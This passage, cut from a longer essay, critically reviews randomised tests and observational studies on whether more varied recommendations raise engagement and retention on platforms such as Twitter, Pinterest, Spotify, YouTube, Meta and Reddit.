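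The researchers randomly gave these newcomers either 20 suggestions from one, two or three clusters, or the usual list. Most people followed some suggestions, ignored others and also followed accounts that weren't suggested, which blurred the differences between the groups. The analysis therefore covers only the roughly 2% who followed all 20. In the one-cluster group, the accounts these people followed were 64% more similar to one another than in the three-cluster group, so the treatment changed the variety of their networks.

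Su and colleagues found no detectable difference in retention between the groups, counting people as retained if they visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining. Results were similar after six and twelve months. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how many tweets they posted or liked in their first 30 days.

In ordinary Twitter data, by contrast, newcomers with more varied networks were more likely to stay. That link was already much weaker among the 500,000 who could have received either kind of list. Su and colleagues conclude that people who build varied networks differ from others in ways that affect whether they stay.

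A randomised experiment on a leading global music-streaming service addressed the question about feeds more directly. Some users received video recommendations from the standard algorithm, and others from a version that recommended more diverse videos. On average, the second group did not watch a wider range of videos and clicked on slightly fewer days. Among active users, however, who account for most of the service's use, each 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations raised the diversity of consumption by 0.55% but did not raise total consumption. Aridor and colleagues cite this experiment when they point out that an algorithm can spread its recommendations without finding titles that people want.

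Two experiments on short-video platforms changed the variety of creators. Hu, Huang and Zhang removed half of the videos by small creators from the recommender's pool, and viewers became more engaged on average. Watch time rose among less active viewers and fell among active ones. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, tested a change in the opposite direction, recommending less popular creators more often. Watch time fell by 1.34%, while uploads rose by 2.71%. The larger supply of videos might attract viewers later.

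Both tests concern aggregate diversity more than the variety in any one person's feed. Ten small creators who all film cycling, for example, add nothing to the range of topics a viewer sees. Still, active users seem to benefit more from variety in both the music and small-creator experiments, and an average over all users hides this difference.

### Neutral results at Pinterest and Bluesky

Some tests added variety and found no change in overall use. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports one at Pinterest, on the page of similar images that opens when someone clicks a Pin. Pinterest's software sorts images of people into four ranges of skin tone, and images of people with lighter skin dominated the page. From March 28 to April 28, 2023, the company changed the fashion results for half of a sample of 638,683 users in six countries, using the same kind of set-scoring method it uses on its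 home feed. The share of result pages with all four ranges among the top 20 images tripled, and images of people with deeper skin tones received about a third more views.

People saved about 15% more images with deeper skin tones, but neither their total saves nor the number of days they used the feature changed significantly. Users who had actively sought out such images before the test saved about 11% more overall. They were too small a part of the sample to raise the average noticeably, and the other users showed no significant change.

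Some of the 15% is mechanical, because people can save only what they see. Views of these images grew by more than saves did, so on those two figures saves per view fell, but the researchers report a higher save rate when they analyse the data search by search. They also found that people hid no more images than before, which suggests the new results did not annoy them.

Pinterest then released the change to everyone. Nine months later, people's saves were still more varied than before the launch, and overall engagement was stable. By then no comparison group remained, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the new design from other changes, and they call this analysis exploratory. The nine-month result also does not measure churn. The researchers drew a fresh random sample of users for it, because users from the original test who were still active would have been unusually loyal.

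A second Pinterest test, with about 838,000 users, added variety in body type to results that were already varied in skin tone. Again, people saved a wider range of images and about the same number in total.

Researchers built their own feeds on the social network Bluesky and tested them for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election on 2,000 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed which varied how extreme its posts were kept the experience positive and exposed people to less contentious material. This is a good result for a feed meant to calm politics, but enjoyment during an eight-week study doesn't show that people will keep using the feed.

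### A small test with a gain that lasted

The film site MovieLens is the awkward case for the sceptics. MovieLens is a non-commercial service on which people rate films and get recommendations. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, recruited 1,859 of its active users for six weeks in late 2022 and tracked them for three more months. They first split people at the median into those whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films and those whose ratings covered a wide one. Within each half, they randomly assigned people to one of three home pages:

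- The usual page, with a notice that the recommendations might look different, so that the notice itself would not set the groups apart.
- A page with an extra row of broad recommendations at the top, drawn from all 24 of the clusters into which the researchers had sorted the films.
- A page with the extra row and a slider, which let people choose how broad the recommendations should be.

| | Usual page | Broad row | Broad row and slider |
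|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow taste:** logins per month, during test | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Logins per month, three months after | 4.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Films added to wishlist per visit, during test | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Films added to wishlist per visit, after | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| **Varied taste:** logins per month, during test | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| Logins per month, three months after | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
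| Films added to wishlist per visit, during test | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Films added to wishlist per visit, after | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

People with narrow taste logged in more often with either new page, and the difference lasted after the site returned to normal, which makes it hard to attribute to novelty. People with varied taste did not log in significantly more. They added fewer films to their wishlists, and the difference was significant with the slider during the test and with the broad row afterwards. They also gave somewhat lower ratings after using the broad row, although they had rated more films during the test.

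People with varied taste may already have been getting a wide enough range, and the broad row may have pushed out films they would have liked. The data are thin for such a fine distinction, with only about 300 people in each group. Sun and colleagues compared eight behavioural measures between several pairs of groups over two periods and counted any difference with a p-value below 0.1, so a few of their findings would be expected from chance alone. The login result for people with narrow taste is stronger than most, with a p-value of 0.003 for the slider during the test.

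### How much weight the null results can bear

Defenders of variety can reply that many of these tests were too small or too short to find a gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in retention in the Twitter trial ran from 4% in one direction to 7% in the other. Su and colleagues analysed roughly 2,500 people per group, about 2% of the 125,000 or so assigned to each. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) reports that daily active users rose by 0.05% when YouTube varied its home page by the purpose of a person's visit, such as exploring or returning to familiar things. The Twitter trial could not have detected an effect of that size.

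The same goes for Pinterest's flat result. The estimate for total saves was a gain of about 0.5%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% loss to a 4% gain. That range includes the 2% loss in time spent that Pinterest saw when it removed the variety step from its home feed. The body-type test was more precise, with a range of roughly −1.4% to +1.6%.

Some of these tests can fairly be criticized as too short. Pinterest's skin-tone test ran for only four weeks, and Sigerson and colleagues' experts estimate that about half of the eventual effect on daily active users appears in that time. The Twitter trial, however, tracked people for up to a year and still found no difference, so its weakness is its small number of participants rather than its length.

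Defenders of variety can also say that the tests added the wrong kind. Variety in a newcomer's contacts, the skin tone of fashion models or the fame of video creators differs from variety in the topics of a feed. In Google's exploration test, enjoyable surprises brought a gain but spread alone did not, which also suggests that the kind of variety matters.

This reply partly supports the sceptics, though. If variety helps only when people turn out to like the varied items, a good recommender might find those items just by predicting better, as Netflix's did. Defenders of variety would need a test that changes only the mix and holds the quality of matching fixed. The music-streaming experiment came closest to that, and it found marginally fewer days with a click.

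The sceptics' evidence has a similar gap. The personalised podcast list ran for two weeks and the X experiment for seven, too short to show whether a narrower feed tires people over a year. Netflix's gains lasted for the full 60 days, but its subscribers were watching a wider range of titles by then, so the test cannot show what better matching would have done without the added variety.

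## The view that variety need not cost clicks

A third group, largely engineers at big platforms, blames the lost clicks on how most recommenders score items. A ranking model usually rates each item separately, so two similar videos both get high scores, even though someone who skips the first will probably skip the second too. In this group's view, a system that scores the page as a whole adds variety only where it helps, and so increases both clicks and the number of users who return.

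### Why the best page is not the best items in order

Suppose a user opens an app wanting either topic A (probability 0.6) or topic B (probability 0.4), and the app has no data showing which. An item on the wanted topic pleases the user half the time, and an item on the other topic never does. If the app can show only one item, an item on topic A is the better choice because it succeeds 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), compared with 20% for topic B.

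With two slots, a ranker that scores items one at a time puts A in both, since any A item beats any B item by 30% to 20%. But the mixed page is more likely to contain something the user likes:

| Page | Chance that at least one item pleases | Average number of items that please |
|---|---|---|
| Two A items | 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% | 0.6 |
| One of each | 0.3 + 0.2 = 50% | 0.5 |

If the first A item fails to please the user, the chance that the user wanted A drops from 60% to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). The second A item's chance of pleasing the user then falls from 30% to 21%, below a B item's 29%.

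The last column of the table shows the opposite. The mixed page is better for someone who wants one film for the evening, but two A items are better for someone who will watch everything on the topic they want. So even in this simple case, whether variety gains or loses clicks depends on how many items people use.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*. In their model, the user wants exactly one type of item, and the recommender knows how likely the user is to want each type but not which items will turn out to be good. The user sees *n* items and uses only the best *k*. If *k* stays small while the list gets longer, the best list is usually varied. If the user uses all *n* items and no type has better items than another, the best list contains only the type the user is most likely to want.

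Their main example comes from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, who imagined a viewer watching romances 70% of the time and action films 30%. Steck worried that a recommender built for accuracy would show this person nothing but romances, and proposed that the list should match the 70/30 split, which he called calibration. Peng and colleagues show that if the viewer watches one film, and film quality follows an exponential distribution (many middling films, few excellent ones), a long list should come out at 70/30 without any bonus for variety. With ten films, and an average film of the wanted genre worth 1, the best of seven romances and three action films is worth

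$$0.7\,H_7 + 0.3\,H_3 = 0.7 \times 2.593 + 0.3 \times 1.833 = 2.365$$

where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ is the average value of the best of $n$ such films. Ten romances are worth $0.7\,H_{10}$, or 2.050, so the mixed list is about 15% better.

The ideal split depends heavily on how quality varies. If quality is spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the formula gives roughly 60/40, because a few romances are enough to find one near the top. If a few films are far better than the rest (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), it gives 84/16, because one more romance might be exceptional. Peng and colleagues also explain why supermarkets give more shelf space to ice cream than to milk, even though milk sells more. Ice cream buyers are fussier than milk buyers, who will accept almost any milk.

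The benefit of variety also depends on how often an item on the wanted topic pleases the user. Suppose that in the example of topics A and B this happens only 10% of the time, which is closer to the click rates of a feed. Two A items then have an 11.4% chance of at least one success, against 10% for the mixed page, because one failure is weak evidence about what the user wants. On a ten-item page, some variety helps again. Seven A items and three B items have a 42% chance of at least one success, against 39% for ten A items, but the average number of successes drops from 0.60 to 0.54. On a short-video app, where people watch dozens of items in a row, that drop could easily outweigh the gain.

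Peng and colleagues call their model stylized. It leaves out satiation and any liking for variety in itself, so they warn against concluding that sameness is best when people use everything they are recommended. The model also does not cover whether people come back.

One small result seems to contradict this view but fits the reasoning behind it. In the *WatchLens* trial, thirty students used a video platform for at least 20 minutes a day over four days, and their total watch time per session was longer when the suggestions after each video were similar to it. Someone who has just chosen a cycling video has shown what they want. Similarly, in the two-topic example, once an A item has pleased the user, another A item succeeds half of the time and a B item never does.

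### Scoring each video in the light of those above it

*CAViaR* (Mahajan, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranker that Meta built to do this kind of updating for Facebook Watch, its video section. One model first scores hundreds of candidate videos separately. A second model then fills the feed from the top down, rescoring the remaining videos at each step given the ones already placed. Ten of its inputs describe the videos already placed, including how similar they are to the candidate and how much their topics overlap with the candidate's. The engineers set no target for variety. If repetition puts a particular person off, the second model should learn to avoid it for that person.

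The team first checked whether the old scores were wrong in the way this view implies. They compared predicted with actual engagement according to how similar a video was to the five before it. The more alike the videos were, the more the old model overestimated engagement, and on a substantial share of the data the error exceeded 4%. The new model was about equally accurate at every level of similarity. This is the most direct evidence for the diagnosis, and it doesn't depend on the results of the live test.

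In the live test, Meta's main engagement measure rose by 1.7%, and the number of people who engaged with videos on a given day rose by 1.6% (1.5% in the paper's summary). Both gains grew from day to day. Mahajan and colleagues don't report the length of the test, the number of users or any confidence intervals. They also didn't measure how varied the live feeds were, so we can only infer from the design that the new feeds were more varied.

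The gain in daily users is also more than twenty times the gain Kuaishou found with ConAlign, perhaps partly because Watch is one section of a larger app. People already on Facebook could have moved to Watch from their friends' posts, which would raise Watch's daily users without bringing anyone back to Facebook.

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, tried something similar one stage earlier. In *Slate-Aware Ranking for Recommendation*, Ren, Han and colleagues (2023) trained the model that cuts hundreds of candidates to 50 on information about the other items people had seen on the same page. The final page isn't known when the model runs live, so the model uses an estimate based on the user's past behaviour. In a seven-day randomised test on a content platform, page views per person rose by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.745%. In a single day's traffic, the Gini index for categories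 fell from 0.725 to 0.713, where 0 means every category gets an equal share and a value close to 1 means a few get nearly everything. These gains came on top of a final stage that already arranged the page as a whole.

### Arranging the whole page at YouTube, Amazon and Spotify

YouTube instead added variety at the last stage of recommendation. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes a home page method that scores sets of videos together, an approach Pinterest adopted three years later. The method learned from users' behaviour how much to penalise similarity. The paper reports "substantial short- and long-term increases in user engagement", so variety did not reduce engagement, even early on. This is consistent with the YouTube test that Sigerson and colleagues' experts cited, in which the gain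 grew steadily.

Wilhelm and colleagues also explain why other attempts might fail. They write that if the model's measure of variety doesn't match what users perceive as varied, diversifying can easily make the recommendations seem worse. For example, a platform that treats a video of a cycling race and a bike repair guide as duplicates would remove a video the user wanted.

An older test at Amazon produced the largest gain in clicks. For the comparison group, the system filled each slot in the stream by drawing a category at random, weighted by how often people in general clicked on it, and showing that category's best item. The new version chose the list as a whole, with each further item from a category adding less to the list's score. *Adaptive, Personalized Diversity for Visual Discovery* (2018) reports that the click-through rate rose by 9.82% and the number of items people viewed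 fell by 1.32%, while sessions stayed the same length. Together those figures imply about 8% more clicks. Each group had at least 100,000 users, and the test ran for at least a week. But the old version already spread its slots over categories, and only the new one took into account how well a category's best item suited the user, so better matching probably explains a good part of the gain.

Spotify's most recent test concerns the mix of music and podcasts on its home screen. Its older method matched the mix to what each person had played over the past 90 days, much as Steck proposed. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, replaced this with a model that chooses the mix each time based on the time of day, the day of the week, the device and the person's habits. The model learns from a reward of 1 if the user streams anything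 from the page and 0 otherwise, which corresponds to the "at least one item pleases" column of the two-topic table. It tries a different mix 1.5% of the time to keep learning.

The share of users who started a stream from the home screen rose by 1.54%, and total minutes streamed on Spotify by 1.28%. Recommended items turned into streams 3.93% more often, and recommended podcasts 36.6% more often. Spotify has used the system since March 2025.

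This test shows that a better-timed mix can raise immediate use. It is weaker evidence about variety, because Feijer and colleagues don't report whether the pages became more mixed overall. If a listener gets only podcasts on the morning commute and only music at night, each page is less varied than before, even though the day as a whole is more varied. The test also did not measure retention, and the researchers list long-term satisfaction as something to add to the reward later.

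Kuaishou's ConAlign gets a similar result with a different method. Zhang and colleagues first ran both groups on the same system for a week to check that they were comparable, then switched one group to the new ranking model. Completed plays rose by 0.277% (95% confidence interval 0.11% to 0.45%), in addition to the small gains in daily users and in the range of people's interests. Sessions also became 0.083% less concentrated on a few categories. The intervals for daily users and interests both start at 0.01%, so those two gains are barely significant.

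ConAlign still scores one video at a time, though, and relies on the randomly inserted videos to correct its predictions. Variety, clicks and retention rose together with ConAlign, but this isn't evidence that page-level scoring makes them rise together.

### Separating the variety from the better ranking

Meta, Tencent and Kuaishou each changed the ranking model, and variety was an outcome. A sceptic can accept every number above and say that people clicked more because the predictions improved, with the extra variety as a harmless side effect. A test that could settle the matter would need four groups. Suppose it came out like this, with clicks under the old system set at 100:

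| | Old category mix | More varied mix |
|---|---|---|
| **Old ranking model** | 100 | 99 |
| **New ranking model** | 101.2 | 101.7 |

In these invented figures, variety reduces clicks by one under the old model and raises them by half a click under the new one, as the third view predicts. If the bottom right figure were 101.0, variety would reduce clicks under both models, but the total would still rise. The three companies compared only the top left group with the bottom right one, so they would have seen a gain in either case.

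Their engineers can fairly reply that they only needed one working system to show that a platform can have more variety without losing clicks. Mahajan and colleagues go further and argue that variety is part of relevance, because how much someone wants a video depends on what they have just seen, and a good prediction has to include that. The reply is sound, but it gives up the causal claim. A platform that already predicts well can't learn from it whether more variety would help, and sceptics can credit the same results to better matching.

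A second reply is that some tests changed only the variety step. Pinterest's ablation did this, as did the YouTube test in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, which found a 0.05% gain in daily users. Engineers can isolate a single component this way even in a very large system. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) reports that a YouTube team compared its full ranking formula with a version that lacked a term for users who leave without clicking. The full formula did 0.12% better on long-term satisfaction (0.06% to 0.18%). Meta could do the same by running its second model without the ten inputs about the videos above.

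One of the cleaner comparisons comes from WeChat's Top Stories feed, which had a simple rule limiting how many items could share a category or tags. *Graph Exploration Matters* (Yang and Xia, 2023) tested three replacements for that rule over a week. The first was a determinantal point process like Pinterest's. The second also adjusted the strength of the similarity penalty to each person. The third, the full system, added a map of which videos people tend to enjoy together, and used it both to find candidates and to space them out.

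| Change from the simple rule | Set-scoring step | With personal strength | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos viewed per person | +0.912% | +1.117% | +2.397% |
| Time spent | no significant change | +0.391% | +0.725% |
| Variety within each person's feed | +0.341% | +0.367% | +2.003% |
| Variety of the candidates | no significant change | no significant change | +4.678% |

Only the first column shows the effect of changing the variety step alone. People viewed more videos that week, but the time they spent did not change significantly, so they may have sampled more videos and watched each for slightly less time. The old feed also already had a variety rule, so the comparison is between a crude way of adding variety and a better one.

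The full system looks best, but the comparison favours it because Yang and Xia measured variety with the same map the system uses to space out its videos. They kept testing it against the simple rule after the first week, and its gain in weekly retention grew over time. By then the candidates, the spacing and the personal adjustment had all changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

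Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) work on pass Culture, a French service that helps young people discover cultural activities. In *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, they still describe diversifying without hurting core business metrics as "a significant industry challenge". The broadest set of live comparisons, reported by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, supports this caution. They tested several methods one by one on a short-video platform with over 100 million daily users, using 10% or 20% of the traffic for 3 to 13 days per test.

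The table below covers two of these methods. The spacing step rewards variety within every run of ten consecutive videos, and the team tried it at the final stage and just before it. The category correction divides a video's predicted score by the average for its category, so a video ranks high when this user is much more likely than most people to enjoy it.

| Change from the normal feed | Spacing, final stage | Spacing, one stage earlier | Category correction |
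|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | +0.423% | +0.732% | +0.423% |
| Comments | −0.255% | −0.819% | −0.429% |
| Long views | −0.219% | +0.917% | +0.175% |
| Average time on the platform | +0.077% | +0.016% | +0.141% |
| Repetition among neighbouring videos | −2.309% | −4.645% | −3.338% |
| Categories seen over the test | −0.059% | −0.181% | +3.360% |

Whether variety reduced engagement here depends on which response the platform cares about, because likes rose and comments fell in all three versions. The spacing step made neighbouring videos less alike by moving the same topics further apart, but it did not widen the range of categories people saw over the whole test. The category correction widened that range and produced the largest gain in time.

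In every row, changing variety alone moved engagement by less than 1% in either direction. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, so some of the smaller ones may be noise, and tests of under two weeks can't show whether anyone kept using the service longer. Meta's 1.7% gain is larger than any of these changes, which makes it more likely that much of it came from better prediction rather than from variety itself.

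## Do people with varied listening stay because of the variety?

The case for variety relies heavily on one correlation. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that people who listened to varied music were up to 25 percentage points less likely to have left Spotify a year later than people with narrow taste who streamed about as much. This supports that case only if the variety itself kept people on the service.

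### How the researchers scored taste

Anderson and colleagues analyzed the listening history of over 100 million paying users, who streamed songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. They mostly left out people on the free plan, because Spotify limits what those users can choose and how often they can skip.

To compare songs, they used a 40-dimensional embedding that Spotify had trained on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. The training method, word2vec, comes from language research. It treats a playlist like a text and learns to predict each song from the songs around it, so songs that often share playlists end up close together. For example, "Yesterday" by the Beatles is near John Lennon's "Imagine". The similarity of two songs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when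 the songs are unrelated.

The score itself comes from Waller and Anderson (2019), in *Generalists and Specialists*, who developed it for communities on the discussion site Reddit. If someone plays song $j$ a total of $w_j$ times, and $\vec s_j$ is the song's position, then the centre of their taste and their GS-score are

$$\vec\mu = \frac{\sum_j w_j \vec s_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad \text{GS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(\vec s_j, \vec\mu)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

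Specialists score higher than generalists. Someone who plays a single song all month scores 1, because the song is its own centre. Someone who plays two unrelated songs equally often has a centre halfway between them, at 45 degrees to each, and scores 0.71. If they play one song three times as often as the other, the centre moves towards the favourite. The cosine is then 0.95 for the favourite and 0.32 for the other song, and the score is the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.79.

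In slides for a talk on the Spotify study, Anderson and colleagues explain that they did not just use entropy because it ignores how similar songs are to one another. One listener plays "Let It Be", "Blackbird" and "Imagine" ten times each. Another plays Slayer's "Angel of Death", Enya's "Only Time" and Miles Davis's "So What" ten times each. Both listeners have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. The second listener's GS-score is 0.58 if the three songs are entirely unrelated, while three songs with a similarity of 0.9 to one another give about 0.97. Across real users the two measures mostly agree. The correlation between the GS-score and entropy over genres is −0.77, which is negative because a high GS-score means narrow taste.

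The GS-score ignores repetition, which matters for boredom. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of how people find music online, treats the lack of repetition in someone's listening history as a separate kind of diversity. A person who plays the same thirty varied songs all month is a generalist by the GS-score but may still be bored with them.

### Who stayed and who paid

For the churn analysis, Anderson and colleagues scored how varied the listening of tens of millions of paying users was in July 2018, then checked who was still active a year later. They grouped users by the number of tracks streamed, so that they compared people who listened about the same amount. They published each group's churn only as a difference, in percentage points, from Spotify's average, which they did not disclose. If the average were 20%, a group at "+5" would have lost 25% of its members.

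They did the same for people on the free plan, this time counting how many had become paying subscribers.

| Percentage points above or below the average | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Churn after a year, least active users | +30 | +5 |
| Churn after a year, highly active users | +3 | −7 |
| Moved from free to paid, most active free users | +3 | +38 |

Generalists were more likely to stay at every level of activity. Among heavy listeners, the GS-score was more closely related to staying than the amount of streaming was, which is surprising because activity is traditionally the best predictor of retention.

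The 35-point gap in conversion is the most dramatic number, but I think it is the least relevant here. People on the free plan can skip only a few songs an hour and can't always pick what they hear. Someone who wants to go from Slayer to Enya runs into those limits sooner than someone who is happy with one kind of music, and so has more to gain from paying. Varied taste would then be a cause of subscribing, but it would not follow that more varied recommendations win subscribers.

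Anderson and colleagues also compared the variety of the streams each user chose, by searching or playing from their own collection, with the variety of those an algorithm or editor chose, such as personalised playlists and radio. For the vast majority of users, the second kind was less varied. People whose taste widened between July 2018 and July 2019 had shifted towards their own playlists and away from radio, charts and personalised lists.

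The researchers leave the reason open. Algorithms may push people towards narrower listening, or people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. Either way, much of the variety in these scores comes from music that people found themselves. A recommender can change only what it offers, and offering more varied music may not have the same effect.

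### How selection can produce the gap

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, half of them keen on music and half casual. 70% of the keen users are generalists, and 10% of all keen users leave within a year. 30% of the casual users are generalists, and 40% of all casual users leave. Within each half, generalists and specialists leave at the same rate, so variety has no effect on retention.

Of the 500 generalists, 350 are keen and 150 are casual, and 35 + 60 = 95 of them (19%) leave. Of the 500 specialists, 150 are keen and 350 are casual, and 15 + 140 = 155 of them (31%) leave. An analyst who sees only taste and churn finds that specialists are 12 points more likely to leave. But if the service turned every specialist into a generalist, 250 people would still leave.

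Keen users make up 70% of the generalists and 30% of the specialists, a difference of 40 points. Casual users are 30 points more likely to leave than keen users, so the difference in mix makes specialists 0.4 × 30 = 12 points more likely to leave than generalists.

Anderson and colleagues did control for activity, and activity is related to keenness. So suppose that 80% of the keen users and 20% of the casual ones stream a lot, and that the analyst compares like with like:

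| Share who leave | Generalists | Specialists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 19% | 31% | 12 points |
| Heavy listeners | 13% | 21% | 8 points |
| Light listeners | 29% | 37% | 8 points |

The control removes only a third of the false effect because one month of streaming is an imperfect measure of how much someone cares about music. Some casual users stream a lot in July because they have a party, and some keen users stream little because they are away.

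The same multiplication applies to the real figures. If churn differs by 30 points between keen and casual users, selection alone could explain the 10-point gap among Spotify's heavy listeners only if keen users were 33 points more common among generalists. The figure for heavy listeners in the invented example is 27 points, so selection could plausibly account for the real gap. The 25-point gap among the least active users would require a difference of 83 points, which is hard to believe. Something else must contribute to the gap in that group, possibly a true effect of variety.

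The link could also come from how the score is calculated. Suppose someone's taste is evenly split between two unrelated genres and, for simplicity, that songs within a genre are identical. If this person streams one song in a month, their score is 1, the score of an extreme specialist. With two streams, the songs come from the same genre half the time, and the average score is 0.85. With four streams it is 0.79, and it approaches the correct value of 0.71 only with many streams. People who barely use the service therefore tend to look narrow because they have so few streams to measure, and they are also likely to leave.

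Sonoda, Seki and Toriumi, in *New Diversity Assessment in News Service Considering User Engagement and Popularity*, found the same relation between volume and variety in news apps, where people who viewed more articles tended to have higher diversity. Comparing people with similar activity is the right way to correct for this, and it works well for heavy listeners, whose scores are reliable because they are based on hundreds of streams. It works less well for light listeners, where the gap is largest, because someone with one stream and someone with ten can easily fall into the same group. The 10-point gap among heavy listeners is therefore the better estimate of how strongly varied listening and retention are related.

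### What else differs between generalists and specialists

The churn analysis adjusts only for activity, but the paper shows that listening variety also differs by age. Anderson and colleagues found that users over 45 chose a narrower range of music for themselves than users aged 18 to 24, while their algorithmic listening was more varied. Some combinations of scores were about seven times as likely in one age group as in the other. If age also affects who keeps a subscription, the link between variety and churn partly reflects age. The paper doesn't report churn by age, so the direction of this bias is unknown.

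Events in people's lives can also change their listening. In *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration* (Kim, Askin and Evans, 2024), an analysis of more than 100 million streams, people's taste widened when they visited new cities and countries, and it widened further during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Both of Spotify's snapshots come from July, a holiday month in much of the world. People who travel in July may also be better able to afford a subscription the following year. This is a guess, but controlling for activity would not rule it out.

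Causation may also run the other way, with committed users developing varied taste because they use the service. *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) found evidence against the idea that streaming traps people in a bubble. In its matched comparison, using the platforms increased the variety of what people consumed, with a much larger increase for TV shows, and widened the gap in variety between social groups.

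Anderson and colleagues ranked each user's listening diversity against that of others with the same activity and followed the ranks from July 2018 to July 2019. The correlation was 0.72 between one month and the next, and still 0.56 after a year. A single month is a noisy measure, as the 0.72 shows, so the underlying trait is probably more stable than 0.56 suggests. If all of the month-to-month change is noise, the corrected correlation is 0.56 ÷ 0.72, or 0.78. The researchers call musical diversity an inherent trait of a user's behaviour.

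A stable trait fits the selection explanation well, because we would expect stability if the score mostly reflects what kind of listener someone is. Stability doesn't prove that explanation, though, because stable habits can have effects, as smoking does. The correlations also cover only people who streamed something in both months, so they exclude anyone who left.

Anderson and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the stability, that if taste settles early, a varied first experience of Spotify could have benefits for years. Twitter's trial with newcomers, described earlier, tested a similar idea for the accounts people follow, and the newcomers with the more varied start were no more likely to stay.

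### The same pattern on Reddit, GitHub and news apps

The link between variety and staying also appears outside music. Waller and Anderson studied Reddit and the programming site GitHub, where they treated each discussion forum or software project as a community and placed communities that shared many members close together. To check that their score for how specialised a user is matched ordinary judgement, they ran an online quiz in which 144 people picked the more specialised user from pairs of Reddit users. When the two users' scores were far apart, people's choices agreed with the scores almost 90% of the time.

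They then scored people's activity in the first half of 2015 and checked whether they were still active in the second half of 2017. Among Reddit users who had written 20 comments, 75% of those in the most generalist quarter were still active, compared with 55% of those in the most specialist quarter. Variety outweighed quite large differences in activity, as 69% of fairly broad users with only 20 comments stayed, compared with 66% of users in the narrowest quarter with 90 comments. On GitHub, generalists were also more likely to stay, but the gap was much smaller.

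Specialists were more likely than generalists to stay in a particular community, though. After joining a new one, they were about twice as likely to contribute for six months in a row on Reddit, and about ten times as likely on GitHub.

These two findings can both be true if people stay on a site as long as they keep at least one interest there. Suppose a specialist belongs to three communities and has a 20% chance of sticking with each, while a generalist belongs to ten and has a 10% chance with each. If the chances are independent, the specialist has a 49% chance of keeping at least one community (1 − 0.8³), and the generalist has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

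This would be a real effect of variety, distinct from relief from boredom. To produce it, a recommender would have to give someone a new lasting interest, and a more mixed page that draws a few curious clicks wouldn't do that. Waller and Anderson suggest that platforms may want to show people more diverse communities, but their data can't distinguish this account from the simpler one, in which people who like Reddit as a whole join more communities.

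They also tested how well variety predicts who leaves, using 464,000 users, half of whom had left. The GS-score alone beat a model that used comment counts and entropy, except among the most active tenth of users. It did especially well for people with little activity, with an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.53, against 0.36 for the other model. A platform could use the GS-score to spot users who are about to leave. But variety could predict who stays without being the reason they stay.

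Several Japanese studies report the pattern for news. Toriumi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Informational Health*, came closest to a causal design, using data from the news company Gunosy. They applied propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each reader was to read varied articles, based on the recorded facts about that reader, and then compares varied and narrow readers with the same estimate. Varied readers were more likely to continue, by 0.28 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021. The paper does not make clear whether these are differences in the share of readers who stayed. If they are, they are as large as the gaps at Spotify.

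The paper's table labels the varied readers an "intervention group", but the readers picked their own articles. Toriumi and Yamamoto also don't list the facts they matched on, and matching can't balance anything the app did not record, such as how much a person cares about the news. The standard errors are small, at 0.004 and 0.007, but they measure only random error. In the example of keen and casual listeners, a sample of ten million would still show the false 8-point gap, with a very small standard error.

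Suganuma, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Article Diversity on retention rates in Online News Service*, found lower retention among people who read similar articles, and suspected that the most extreme of these readers behave differently from the rest. In a companion paper in Japanese, Suganuma and colleagues compared reading and retention on a popular news app before and after a major change to its recommender. People who read a narrow range of articles left more often in both periods. People who read an extremely wide range did not necessarily stay longer, and the relation between variety and retention partly changed with the recommender.

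If the score only recorded a fixed trait of the reader, a new recommender should not have changed the relation. But a new recommender also changes how relevant the articles are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety. The paper's Japanese title translates roughly as "Diversity of news articles raises engagement", a causal claim that an analysis of logs can't establish.

In a third Japanese study, Sasaki, Okura and Ono (2022) found that people who read a wider variety of articles in a news app were more likely to keep using it, read more articles later and visited more often. They also found that part of this variety came from the app, which places articles using several methods that are personalised to different degrees.

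These studies are less independent than they seem. Ashton Anderson is an author of both the Spotify and the Reddit work, and Fujio Toriumi is an author of most of the news studies. All the studies also measure what people chose to consume, so their results would be the same if being devoted led users to explore more, even if variety didn't make anyone stay.

### What happens when researchers change something

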